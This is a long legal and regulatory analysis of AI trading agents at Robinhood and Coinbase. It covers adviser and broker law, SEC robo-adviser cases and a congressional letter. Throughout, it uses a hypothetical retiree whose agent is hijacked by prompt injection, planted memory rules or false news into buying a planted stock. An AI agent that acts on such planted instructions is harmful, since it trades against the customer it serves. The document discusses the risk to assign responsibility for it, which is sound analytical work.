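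On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, for customers who would never set up an MCP connection. The customer names an agent, opens an agentic account and picks a model. In a demonstration Roberts (2026) saw for Fortune, the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week, but Robinhood promised the agents only "soon" and to "eligible U.S. customers".

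Trade approvals are on by default in the built-in version, but the customer can turn them off. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a standing instruction around the clock. Customers can also subscribe to data services from 11 companies, including an $8-a-month tool that tracks social media posts about thousands of US stocks. Outsiders can post false stories on social media for free, so a feed the customer pays for could mislead her agent.

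Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July. By late September more than 150,000 customers had one, only about half a per cent of Robinhood's total. Robinhood reported that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times for each customer with an agentic account. A tool use can be as minor as checking a share price, though Roberts described these uses as transactions. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers mainly used their agents for research, and that others were making different agents compete against each other.

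Roberts reported that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. The company compares an agent's suggestions to something a customer might hear from a friend or find on the internet. It took a similar position on an earlier in-house chatbot, whose *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* has a section headed "Not Investment Advice; No Recommendations". Two other trading platforms, Public and eToro, also let customers connect outside agents through MCP.

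### Coinbase's registered adviser

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase chose the opposite legal status for its agent, Coinbase Advisor. It offers the agent through a subsidiary, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, which is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. The agent builds portfolios of crypto, shares and derivatives to fit the customer's goals, and it can alert her to new opportunities or risks. Every action needs her approval.

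Firms must give retail clients a short summary of the relationship, known as Form CRS. In Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the firm accepts an adviser's duty to act in the client's best interest. It charges no advisory fee, but it discloses a conflict of interest because its affiliates may earn money from the client's trades and share it with the firm.

The firm promises fairly little beyond that. It does not monitor clients' accounts, though it periodically reviews the model's outputs. If the agent recommended a stock to the retiree because of a false takeover report, the firm would not be watching her account when the truth came out. Coinbase also warns that the agent's output may be inaccurate and should not be a customer's only source. Registration does not make the model harder to fool, but it helps the retiree because a particular company has admitted owing her a fiduciary duty.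 A dispute over a bad recommendation could therefore begin with whether the company took enough care.

The technology does not explain why the two companies took different positions. Both put a language model inside an app, give it market data and the customer's details, and let her ask what to buy. Robinhood's agent can also trade without her approval, while Coinbase's cannot, yet Robinhood accepts less responsibility for its agent. Robinhood does have a registered adviser. This subsidiary manages portfolios for a percentage fee and had more than 285,000 customers by late April, according to The Information.

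A firm's description of itself does not settle its legal status, however. That depends on what it does.

### Who is an investment adviser?

The Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser, with some exceptions, as any person in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A "person" can be a human being or a company. Software is neither, so any duty must fall on someone behind the agent.

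An agent that tells the retiree to buy a particular fund is giving advice about securities. If she tells it to buy $200 of Ford shares and it does, it has only carried out an order. An agent that picks a stock and buys it without telling her may still be advising her. In *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977), the federal appeals court in New York held that people who manage others' money can be advisers because they advise their clients by controlling what the clients buy and sell.

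The other two parts of the definition, compensation and being in the business of giving advice, are broader than they look. In 1987 guidance, SEC staff counted any economic benefit as compensation, including a single fee for advice and other services. Advice did not have to be a firm's main activity. The staff considered a firm to be in the business if it presented itself as an adviser, charged separately for advice, or gave specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions.

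The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The leading case on this exclusion is the Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe was a registered adviser until the SEC revoked his firm's registration in 1981, after convictions that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that told subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold, and the SEC sued to stop him.

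The Court ruled for Lowe. His newsletters qualified for the exclusion because they gave every subscriber the same advice and offered disinterested commentary to the public on a regular schedule. The Court contrasted this with the "fiduciary, person-to-person relationships" that advisers have with clients. It also distinguished real publishers from people who tout particular stocks or send tips whenever the market moves. Three justices preferred to decide the case under the First Amendment, but they drew a similar line, defining an adviser as someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand".

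An agent that reads the retiree's balances and suggests a trade for her would have trouble qualifying as a publisher under this test. A data service that sends every subscriber the same weekly figures is much more likely to qualify. Real-time trading alerts fall in between, because they are impersonal but are sent in response to market events.

Under a separate exclusion for brokers, a broker that gives advice is not an adviser if the advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and the broker receives no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC interpreted this to mean that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account could not rely on the exclusion, although temporary or limited discretion might be acceptable.

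### Who is a broker, and what is a recommendation?

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as a person in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others. Courts look at several factors, including whether the person earns a fee on each trade, handles customers' money, negotiates deals or gives investment advice.

A 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Coinbase* gives some idea of how courts might treat software that connects customers to a market. Coinbase's Wallet app let users find prices on outside crypto exchanges and trade there, for a percentage fee. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the SEC's claim that this made Coinbase an unregistered broker. She noted that Coinbase did not control the users' assets and that comparing prices was not the same as recommending investments. The ruling helps the makers of software that only passes on orders much more than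 the makers of software that also chooses what to buy.

A broker owes a duty under Reg BI only when it makes a recommendation. When the SEC adopted the rule, it kept FINRA's facts-and-circumstances approach to deciding what counts as a recommendation and named two considerations: whether a message could reasonably be taken as a call to action, and whether it would reasonably influence the customer to trade a particular security. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

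Brokers faced a version of this problem when they first moved online. In *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, gave examples of what websites could do without making a recommendation. A firm could offer a search tool that let customers sort stocks by their own criteria. But if a customer entered her age, finances and risk tolerance and the software returned a list of specific securities to buy, the firm had made a recommendation, even if no human broker had spoken to her.

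### When the customer brings her own agent

Robinhood is a broker, so it owes the retiree a broker's general duties, such as seeking good prices for her orders, whoever or whatever places them. But when she connects an outside agent, Robinhood does not seem to recommend anything. It supplies prices, a search tool and order warnings, much like the permitted website of 2001, and the choice of stock comes from elsewhere. Trading firms pay Robinhood for customers' orders, as The Information notes, so it benefits from the agent's trades. But those payments do not make a broker an adviser if it gave no advice.

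Robinhood might still make a recommendation earlier on, because Reg BI covers recommendations about which type of account to open as well as which securities to buy. A public advertisement for agentic accounts would probably not count as a recommendation, but a message urging the retiree to open one might, if Robinhood sent it after looking at her holdings. Robinhood would then need a reasonable basis to believe that such an account was in her best interest, although it warns that the product "may not be appropriate for all investors".

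Whether the builder owes a fiduciary duty depends mostly on whether it is paid. Suppose a start-up charges $30 a month for a trading agent that studies each customer's portfolio and tells her what to buy, or buys it for her. The start-up is giving personalised advice as a business and charging for it, so it looks like an investment adviser whether or not it has registered. It might also be a broker, particularly if it takes a cut of every trade. A programmer who gives away the code for an agent receives no compensation and probably owes no fiduciary duty. If the retiree assembled the agent herself, the Act doesn't cover her, because it covers only people who advise others.

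Many customers will connect ChatGPT or Claude to their accounts instead of using the start-up's agent. The company that developed the model is then also the deployer, and its status is harder to determine. When its assistant tells the retiree to buy a particular fund, it is giving advice about a security. She may pay a monthly subscription for the assistant, and under the staff's 1987 view, it would not matter that the subscription also covers help with recipes and emails. An assistant with many millions of users presumably answers questions about particular stocks more than rarely.

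A developer would reply that it sells a general tool and does not hold itself out as an adviser, and that the customer decides what to use the tool for. This argument is reasonable when the customer asks an assistant to explain bonds, but weaker if the developer promotes the model for investing or offers a ready-made connection to a brokerage. Judges might also hesitate to subject every answer about a stock to securities regulation, given the free-speech concerns in *Lowe*. No court seems to have decided the question for a general-purpose assistant.

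Jeff Le Riche and colleagues at the law firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, also say it is unsettled who the adviser is. They say it could be the developer, the platform or any firm that licenses the tool to customers. They think the SEC may answer the question case by case through enforcement, and that firms could litigate the results for years. In the meantime, the retiree could lose money on the planted stock, and everyone involved could deny having advised her.

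### When the agent comes with the app

When a brokerage offers a built-in agent, one company again fills most of the roles. Robinhood holds the account, offers the agent, decides which models a customer can choose and connects them to its trading system. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, an undated document for staff who tested an in-app agent before its release, calls the agent "a first-party experience" that runs on another company's model. Robinhood operates the tools, the interface and the "skills" that come with the agent. These are not the terms that customers accept, and the product may have changed before its release.

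Robinhood said in the same agreement that it did not write or endorse the agent's responses, because the outside model generated them. It also said that the agent was "not an investment adviser" and that the tester was responsible for the strategy and the trades. Robinhood would presumably argue much the same about customers.

That argument looks weak when the agent chooses the security. Suppose the retiree asks for a fund that pays more than her savings account, and the agent reads her holdings, names a fund and offers to buy $50,000 of it. This is a call to action about a particular security, tailored to her and shown in her broker's app. It closely resembles the software that the 2001 notice treated as making a recommendation. That she asked first does not help Robinhood much, since customers have always asked their brokers what to buy. Using an outside model probably does not help much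 either, since a broker that licensed a stock-picking program and showed customers the results would have difficulty blaming the program's author.

Switching off trade approvals makes the agent more like an adviser. The agent may buy investments without first sending the retiree a message, but Reg BI could still apply to Robinhood, because the SEC has treated trades that brokers made without a customer's specific authorisation as implicit recommendations. Robinhood could also lose the broker's exclusion from the Advisers Act. If the law attributes the agent's decisions to Robinhood, letting the agent choose any investment would give Robinhood nearly the unlimited discretion that the SEC said was not incidental to brokerage, while letting it only buy a named index fund on the first of each month would give Robinhood almost no discretion.

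The price of the agent might matter too. Robinhood planned to offer GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and to charge the standard rate for the other models, based on how much text they process. If that charge is for advice, it could be special compensation, and Robinhood could lose the exclusion even without discretion. Robinhood could answer that it is only passing on the cost of computing.

The model's developer has a more distant relationship with the customer here than when she connects its assistant directly. It sells a service to Robinhood, which decides how to present the model and what it can do. These are reasons to think that Robinhood, rather than the developer, owes the duty. Most of the data services are even less likely to owe it, provided they send the same information to every subscriber and do not tell her agent what to buy.

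Robinhood's disclaimers do not yet reflect this change. In the disclosure at the bottom of the page advertising its built-in agents, Robinhood still describes a product that connects a "third-party AI agent" and repeats that it does not control, supervise or recommend such agents. That is a poor description of an agent that Robinhood sets up for the customer and presents as ready to trade, though it may be a fair one of an agent she found on her own.

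### Is this self-directed trading?

Brokers call an account self-directed when the customer makes her own decisions and the broker carries them out. Robinhood describes agentic accounts on its help page as "a type of self-directed, individual investing account." It has good reason to want this classification, which would keep the accounts outside Reg BI.

There is a serious case for this view. The customer decides to use an agent, chooses how much money to risk, sets the strategy and can disconnect the agent at any time. Brokers have long accepted orders from customers who use their own trading programs or follow a friend's tips, and nobody expects the broker to check the program or the tips. With an outside agent, Robinhood may see an order for 500 shares without knowing what the customer asked for or what the agent read. If it had to vouch for every such order, it might ban outside agents.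 Some customers would then go back to what Robinhood calls "workarounds", such as an agent that clicks through the brokerage's website with the customer's password. That would be less secure, because those customers would lose the separate account, and agents that operate a screen can be easier to hijack.

How much a customer directs an agent's trades depends on her instructions. If she tells it to buy Ford, she has directed the trade, but if she asks it to grow her savings and it buys a company she has never heard of, she has directed very little. Robinhood acknowledged a difference in May, when it warned that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing". The version on its help page now refers only to "traditional investing". The comparison with a friend also fails, because a friend cannot place orders in her account and was not supplied by her broker.

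Robinhood may also know more than the first argument assumes. In May it told customers that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review exactly what they had asked the agent to do and what the agent had done. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the company cannot see what an agent does, though reviewing one dispute afterwards is much easier than checking every trade beforehand.

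The self-directed label seems even stranger when an outsider manipulates the agent. Calling the purchase of the planted stock self-directed treats the retiree as having made a decision that an outsider made against her interests. She did expose herself to that risk by choosing to connect the agent. But she may not have known that an agent could follow instructions planted on a web page, and she would not have learned this from Robinhood's risk disclosure.

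For the broker's duties, the label fits an outside agent reasonably well, especially when the customer names the security or sets a precise rule, but it does not fit a built-in agent that chooses investments for her. Robinhood has aimed its built-in agent at people with no particular knowledge of AI, who are the least able to supervise an agent.

### Congress asks the SEC

On 23 June 2026, within a month of Robinhood's launch, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman put many of these questions to the SEC in a letter to its chairman, Paul Atkins. They asked 13 questions in all and requested written answers by 31 July. Six other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also signed the letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

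The sixth question in the letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) is whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves a broker of any of its obligations, including those under Reg BI. The next two are when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether those who provide or control agents must act in the user's best interest. Another is whether the SEC has required safeguards such as position limits, trade approvals and transaction logs.

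In Question 12, the members ask whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents could act on "manipulated information, prompt-injection attacks, or social media rumors", as well as on outdated or invented facts. The question covers both hijacking and deception. They do not ask who would be responsible if such an attack succeeded, although the answers to the earlier questions would largely settle that. The members also urge the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on predictive software, but that proposal dealt with firms' own conflicts of interest.

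*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that the SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. This may mean little, because the SEC had no obligation to answer a request from members of the minority party and could have replied privately.

Atkins had already given a partial answer in a speech in May. According to the blog, he said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. Under this principle, Robinhood would be responsible for a built-in agent. The principle is much less helpful when, as elmerdata.ai points out, the broker provides the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. Robinhood can say that it deployed only the connection, and the model's developer can say that it deployed only a general assistant. If both are right,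 the retiree deployed the trading agent herself, and the principle doesn't cover her because she is not a regulated firm.

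## What have the SEC's cases against robo-advisers established?

It is usually clear who owes a robo-adviser's client a duty, because one registered firm runs the software and gives the advice. The SEC has brought cases against such firms since 2018, and these are the closest thing to a body of precedent on automated investment advice. They are weak precedents because every firm discussed below settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the orders often state that the findings bind nobody else. The cases show how the SEC interprets the law, but no judge has tested that interpretation.

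### Tax-loss harvesting at Wealthfront and Betterment

Two of the main cases concern software that tries to reduce clients' tax bills. Suppose the retiree paid $20,000 for a fund that is now worth $17,000. If she sells it, she can set the $3,000 loss against gains elsewhere and pay less tax. This is called tax-loss harvesting. A robo-adviser can do it automatically and immediately buy a similar fund to keep her invested. But if she buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days of the sale, it counts as a "wash sale" and she cannot use the loss that year.

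Wealthfront, a robo-adviser with more than $11 billion under management, told clients in a white paper that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. It made this claim from October 2012 to May 2016. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront had not programmed its software to monitor accounts for such trades. A wash sale could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or a client ordered a trade.

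At least 31 per cent of the accounts in the programme had some wash sales, but the sums were small. Wash sales made up about 2.3 per cent of the losses that Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016. *SEC takes first aim at robos*, in Financial Planning, quotes an estimate that they reduced the average client's yearly harvest from 5.8 per cent to 5.67, or $65 less in losses to deduct on a $50,000 account. The SEC objected to a false sentence in the white paper, and did not find that the wash sales made the software a bad product.

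The SEC also faulted Wealthfront for retweeting praise from its own employees, its investors and clients who earned free services by referring others, without disclosing their interest. The firm had also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals. Wealthfront knew or should have known that the people it retweeted stood to gain, and it was responsible for republishing their tweets. An agent that repeats a stock owner's claims to the retiree also passes on praise from someone with a stake in it. Wealthfront's case differs in that its staff chose the tweets to advertise the firm.

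Betterment cut back a service without updating its description. Until January 2016, its software checked each client's account for losses every trading day. Because of constraints on trading volume, Betterment then split its clients into two groups and checked each group on alternate days. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the firm neither analysed how the change would affect clients nor told them about it. Some of its marketing still promised daily checks in 2019. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.

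Betterment also stopped harvesting certain losses for clients who held both a Betterment portfolio and one designed by an outside manager. This was sensible because the two portfolios might trade the same funds and cause tax problems, but Betterment did not explain it to clients. At least 3,200 accounts lost a total of about $1 million in potential benefits.

Two coding errors at Betterment switched tax-loss harvesting off altogether for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. One error stopped two databases from working together, and the other affected joint trust accounts. Each lasted more than two and a half years. Betterment learned of one from a client and of the other from an outside adviser who asked why so little harvesting was happening. The accounts lost about $1.1 million in potential tax benefits.

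The SEC grouped the coding errors with the other problems as facts that Betterment had misstated or left out, although most people would call the errors bad service because clients did not get what they asked for. The SEC based its antifraud finding on section 206(2), the negligence provision.

The SEC also criticised how Betterment managed changes to its software. In July 2017 the firm adopted an "Algorithm Governance Policy", which required its compliance chief to check whether each change made a disclosure out of date, but the false statements continued for almost two more years. The SEC found that, until April 2021, Betterment lacked adequate procedures to make sure that its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other. Keeping disclosures accurate would be even harder for a firm whose agent runs on another company's model, because the developer might update the model and the agent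 might then treat web pages differently, although the firm's own engineers had changed nothing.

In July 2018 Betterment added a sentence to its client contract saying that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses, but it did not tell existing clients. The SEC found that the firm breached its fiduciary duty by changing the contract in important ways without notice. An adviser that discovers a weakness in its AI agent would therefore risk breaching its duty if it added a disclaimer without telling clients.

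Betterment (2023) pointed out that the problems involved less than 1 per cent of all the losses it had harvested. Clients lost about $4 million in total, an average of no more than $160 per affected account. Betterment still paid a penalty of $9 million, more than twice what the clients lost, which was to be distributed to them.

### Cash at Schwab and Ally

The other two large cases concern conflicts of interest. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee. But it kept 6 to 29.4 per cent of each portfolio in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

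This could cost a client as much as an ordinary fee. Suppose the retiree put $50,000 into such an account and the software held a fifth of it in cash. If the investments returned 6 per cent a year and the cash paid 1 per cent, she would earn $500 less than if she had been fully invested, the same amount a 1 per cent advisory fee would have cost her.

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that it used a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" to set the amount of cash in their portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analyses showed that in most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said Schwab actually decided the amount "by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab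 paid $187 million to clients and had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures and marketing.

Of the SEC's robo-adviser cases, the one against Schwab comes closest to being about bad advice, because the firm had evidence that its portfolios would usually do worse. Even so, the SEC charged Schwab with failing to tell clients about that evidence rather than with giving bad advice.

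Ally Invest Advisors did something similar on a smaller scale. In September 2019 it began offering a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee, partly to attract novice investors, and for the next three years it recommended this account by default. Ally kept 30 per cent of each account in cash, which it described as a buffer against risk. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), it did not mention that it had picked that figure partly to make up for the lost fees. An outside clearing broker held the cash and paid Ally's affiliated brokerage a share of the interest, and Ally's affiliated bank earned money by lending out some of the deposits.

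Until October 2022, Ally also told clients that it managed their portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing expected return against risk, but it applied the theory only to the 70 per cent not held in cash. Ally did not disclose the conflict over the cash until August 2025. It paid a $500,000 penalty and had to send a copy of the order to every affected client.

Ally kept 30 per cent of every account in the programme in cash. That might be about right for the retiree, who lives partly off her savings, but a 30-year-old saving for retirement would probably want much less. The SEC never said that 30 per cent was too much, and it did not examine whether the percentage suited each client, as it would have in a case about the duty of care.

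The law firm Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* (2026) concludes that an adviser's fiduciary duty does not shrink when an algorithm delivers its decisions. That is right, but the algorithm had little to do with this case. People at Ally chose the 30 per cent, knew why, and left the reason out of the disclosures. The same is true of Schwab. Neither case establishes much about a firm whose software makes a decision that nobody at the firm intended.

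### Advertised returns and claims about AI

The remaining cases are about marketing. Hedgeable, a small robo-adviser with $81 million under management, published a "Robo-Index" that compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), Hedgeable counted only clients who had stayed invested for a full calendar year (22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015) and left out 1,104 others. Clients who stay are more likely to have done well. For the competitors, Hedgeable estimated an average client's returns from what it learned by opening accounts on their websites.

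Hedgeable also reported its two-year return of 4.2 per cent as an annual return, when the correct annual figure was 2.07 per cent. Nobody at the firm had to review what it posted online, and its chief compliance officer did not know that social media posts counted as marketing.

The SEC fined Emperor Investments $25,000 for similar marketing claims and for undisclosed payments to bloggers, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021). Wahed Invest, which offers portfolios that comply with Islamic law, paid $300,000 in 2022 after advertising funds that did not exist. Titan advertised a 2,700 per cent return based on three weeks of a hypothetical account, according to FindKnowDo's *Investment Adviser Fined for Misleading Ads Based on Hypothetical Performance*. It settled for more than $1 million, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023).

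Two more cases explicitly concern AI. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) charged Delphia and Global Predictions with telling clients that they used AI in ways they did not. Delphia had claimed to train its AI on collective data to make early investment predictions, and paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*. Both cases concerned claims about AI that the firms did not have, so they reveal little about how the SEC would treat AI that works badly.

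### Why the SEC pursues disclosure

The table covers the five main robo-adviser cases. Section 204 of the Advisers Act requires firms to keep records, and section 207 prohibits false statements in SEC filings. Section 206(4) is a second antifraud provision, under which the SEC has made rules on advertising and written compliance programmes.

| Firm | What it misstated or left out | Harm to clients | Provisions violated | Payment |
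|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | Claimed to monitor all accounts for wash sales | Wash sales equal to about 2.3% of harvested losses | 204, 206(2), 206(4), 207 | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable (2018) | Compared its returns with competitors' using under 4% of its clients | No estimate | 204, 206(2), 206(4) | $80,000 |
| Schwab (2022) | Hid evidence that its cash holdings would usually reduce returns | Lower returns in most market conditions | Antifraud provisions, including the advertising rule | $187 million |
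| Betterment (2023) | Hid less frequent checks, a restriction and two coding errors | About $4 million in potential tax benefits | 204, 206(2), 206(4) | $9 million |
| Ally (2026) | Hid that its cash holdings partly replaced lost fees | No estimate | 206(2) | $500,000 |

In all five cases the SEC faulted the firm for what it told clients or failed to tell them. It also found weak compliance programmes at Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Betterment. It did not find in any of the five cases that a client's portfolio was unsuitable.

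This is probably because disclosure cases are easier to prove. The SEC could compare Wealthfront's white paper with what the software did and see that they did not match. To show that the advice was careless, it would have needed evidence of what a careful adviser would have recommended to each client, and the firm could have blamed any loss on the market. It also helps the SEC that a robo-adviser follows fixed rules, which investigators can read in the code. They could not work out the behaviour of an agent built on a language model that way, and would have to rely on tests and on records of what it did.

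A firm could still face a disclosure case after an outsider manipulated its agent if the firm had exaggerated the agent's defences. Suppose the firm told the retiree that its agent ignores any instruction it finds on a web page. That claim would be false in the same way as Wealthfront's, because it would be true most of the time but not always. The SEC would not have to prove that the firm could have stopped the attack, or even that the retiree lost money.

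Such a case would be harder to bring against a firm that promised little. Advisers must disclose material facts whatever they advertise, but the SEC might think that a general warning about inaccurate output, like Coinbase's, already covers inaccuracy caused by a stranger. If a fuller warning were enough, the firm could comply by adding a paragraph to its disclosures, and the planted stock could still end up in the retiree's account.

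The SEC has relied on disclosure even more under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. He took office on 21 April 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*. A footnote in the law firm Stradley's *SEC Settles Charges With Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2026) says that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under Atkins have rested on the duty to disclose conflicts of interest, rather than on the broader duty, including the duty of care, that the SEC set out in 2019. Stradley does not name the exception.

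The SEC under Atkins has also brought fewer compliance cases against advisers that failed to carry out their own written policies, according to Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus*. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Charges Investment Adviser for Alleged Conflicts Disclosure Failures* (2026) points out that the SEC did not charge Ally with a compliance violation.

A firm whose manipulated agent buys the planted stock has no hidden income to disclose, so the SEC would more naturally charge it with breaching the duty of care or having a weak compliance programme. The SEC now brings both kinds of charge less often. But Stradley's observation covers only about the first year of Atkins's term. The statute has not changed, and a later chairman could return to the older approach.

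### Two Sigma's altered models

None of the robo-adviser cases involved manipulation, so the closest precedents are other cases. One is the SEC's January 2025 settlement with two affiliated investment advisers, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, which use computer models to predict how securities will perform and trade for clients based on those predictions.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, secretly changed at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. Wu allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and he earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts it had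 not intended, and some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm later repaid.

The SEC charged Two Sigma eight months before it charged Wu, even though the firm was the victim of this scheme. According to the SEC, Two Sigma had known for years about weaknesses in its models but had not responded reasonably, and it lacked reasonable policies to govern them. It violated the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions and compliance rule, as well as a whistleblower-protection rule. Two Sigma's two advisory firms paid $90 million in penalties. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting enforcement director, said that advisers must act "both proactively and reactively" to minimise operational risks to clients.

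The Two Sigma case is the best support in the SEC's record for holding a firm responsible when someone else has corrupted its software. The firm did not want the trades and was deceived, as a deployer would be if an outsider hijacked its agent. The SEC faulted Two Sigma for failing to fix a known weakness, and the case did not depend on a broken promise to clients.

Planted memories resemble Wu's scheme most closely. An outsider who inserts a false rule into an agent's stored notes changes how the agent will handle accurate information later, much as Wu's changes altered how Two Sigma's models handled market data. False news resembles the scheme less, because the agent works as designed and only the information is wrong.

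Wu also worked for Two Sigma, which gave him access to its models and could supervise him. The firm could have restricted who could change a model that was already trading. A deployer has no such control over someone who writes a web page, but it can control what its agent saves to memory and which trades the agent may place. The comparison is therefore stronger for memory and trading permissions than for what the agent reads.

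The weaknesses also differ, because Two Sigma could presumably have fixed its problem, whereas nobody has found a way to stop every prompt injection. Deployers certainly know about this weakness, since model developers publish attack success rates. The SEC required a reasonable response, and it has not yet had to decide what that means for a weakness that a firm can reduce but not remove.

### Voya's support line

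Over six days in 2016, outsiders phoned the support line of Voya Financial Advisors, a broker-dealer and investment adviser in Iowa. They pretended to be the firm's contractors and asked for new passwords, and support staff believed them. The intruders used the passwords to see personal information about 5,600 customers. They then used that information to create new online profiles and open three customers' account documents.

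The SEC (2018) found that Voya had failed to cut off the intruders because of weaknesses in its security procedures. Similar frauds had already exposed some of these weaknesses. Voya had also failed to apply its procedures to the systems its contractors used, although contractors made up the largest part of its workforce. It paid $1 million and had to hire an independent consultant to evaluate its policies.

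Like a hijacked agent, a support worker who resets a password for an impostor has legitimate access and acts on a false message that looks genuine. The SEC judged Voya by its procedures for staff and did not treat the impostors' lies as an excuse. Robert Cohen, who led the SEC's cyber unit, said firms must fit such procedures to their "specific business models" and update them as risks change. By that reasoning, a firm that gives an agent access to accounts would need procedures written for agents.

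Voya violated the Safeguards Rule, which protects customers' confidential information, and the Identity Theft Red Flags Rule, which the SEC was enforcing for the first time. The Safeguards Rule covers brokers as well as advisers, whether or not they have recommended anything. So if an outsider tricked a broker's own agent into revealing the retiree's holdings, the broker could face a case like Voya's, even if it successfully argued that it never gave her advice. If she had connected an outside agent herself, the broker could answer that she had chosen to share the information.

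Neither rule covers the quality of an investment. If planted text leads the agent to buy a stock but not to leak anything, the retiree has lost money, but nobody has obtained her confidential information or stolen her identity. The Red Flags Rule might come closer to applying if the text were written to look like her permission for the trade, since that is a kind of impersonation and an ordinary false news story is not.

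Voya could also have used familiar precautions, such as calling a contractor back on a number it already had. A caller's identity is a single fact that the firm can check. Checking what an agent reads on 50 web pages about a company is much harder, because a page's author may be who he claims to be and still be lying about the stock.

None of these cases involved an AI agent that an outsider steered, and the SEC's later case against Wu again concerned an insider. A case involving such an agent would be surprising this soon, because the SEC's orders against Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment came two and a half to four years after the main misstatements ended. Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents only in May 2026, so at that pace a case about an attack on one of those agents might not appear until late 2028 or later.

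## What do the SEC and FINRA now expect of firms that use AI agents?

A firm that wants to offer an AI agent today cannot wait years for the SEC to bring a case about one, so it has to work from what the SEC and FINRA have already published, which ranges from binding rules to blog posts. They wrote most of it before firms offered agents to the public, and little of it deals with outsiders manipulating those agents.

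### What binds a firm and what does not

The securities statutes, and the rules the SEC makes under them after publishing a draft for public comment, bind every firm they cover. FINRA's rules, which generally need the SEC's approval, bind its member brokers. A firm that breaks a rule can face a penalty even if no customer has lost money. The SEC's commissioners can also publish their interpretation of a statute, as they did for the fiduciary duty in 2019. Courts need not accept that interpretation, but firms can learn from it what the agency will argue.

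Documents from the SEC's staff carry less weight. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities*, which lists what its examiners planned to look at, opens with a disclaimer that the commissioners neither approved nor disapproved the content and that the document has "no legal force or effect". Officials make a similar disclaimer before speeches. FINRA (2025) also states that its annual oversight report creates no new requirements and that firms should not infer that they must adopt the practices it describes.

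Compliance officers read these documents closely anyway, because examiners can demand a firm's records, list its failings in a letter and refer serious ones to enforcement staff. A firm will also find it harder to claim it didn't know about a risk that a regulator has described in public. But to charge a firm, the SEC has to show that it broke a statute or a rule, not just that it ignored a speech.

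### The compliance rule

The SEC would most naturally respond to a badly supervised agent with Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule that featured in several of the robo-adviser cases. The rule requires a registered adviser to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said that a firm without adequate policies would violate the rule even if it had broken no other law.

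Suppose a registered adviser gives the retiree an agent that reads the open web, but the adviser has no written procedure on which trades need approval or what the agent may save to memory. The SEC could charge the adviser even if no outsider has attacked the agent.

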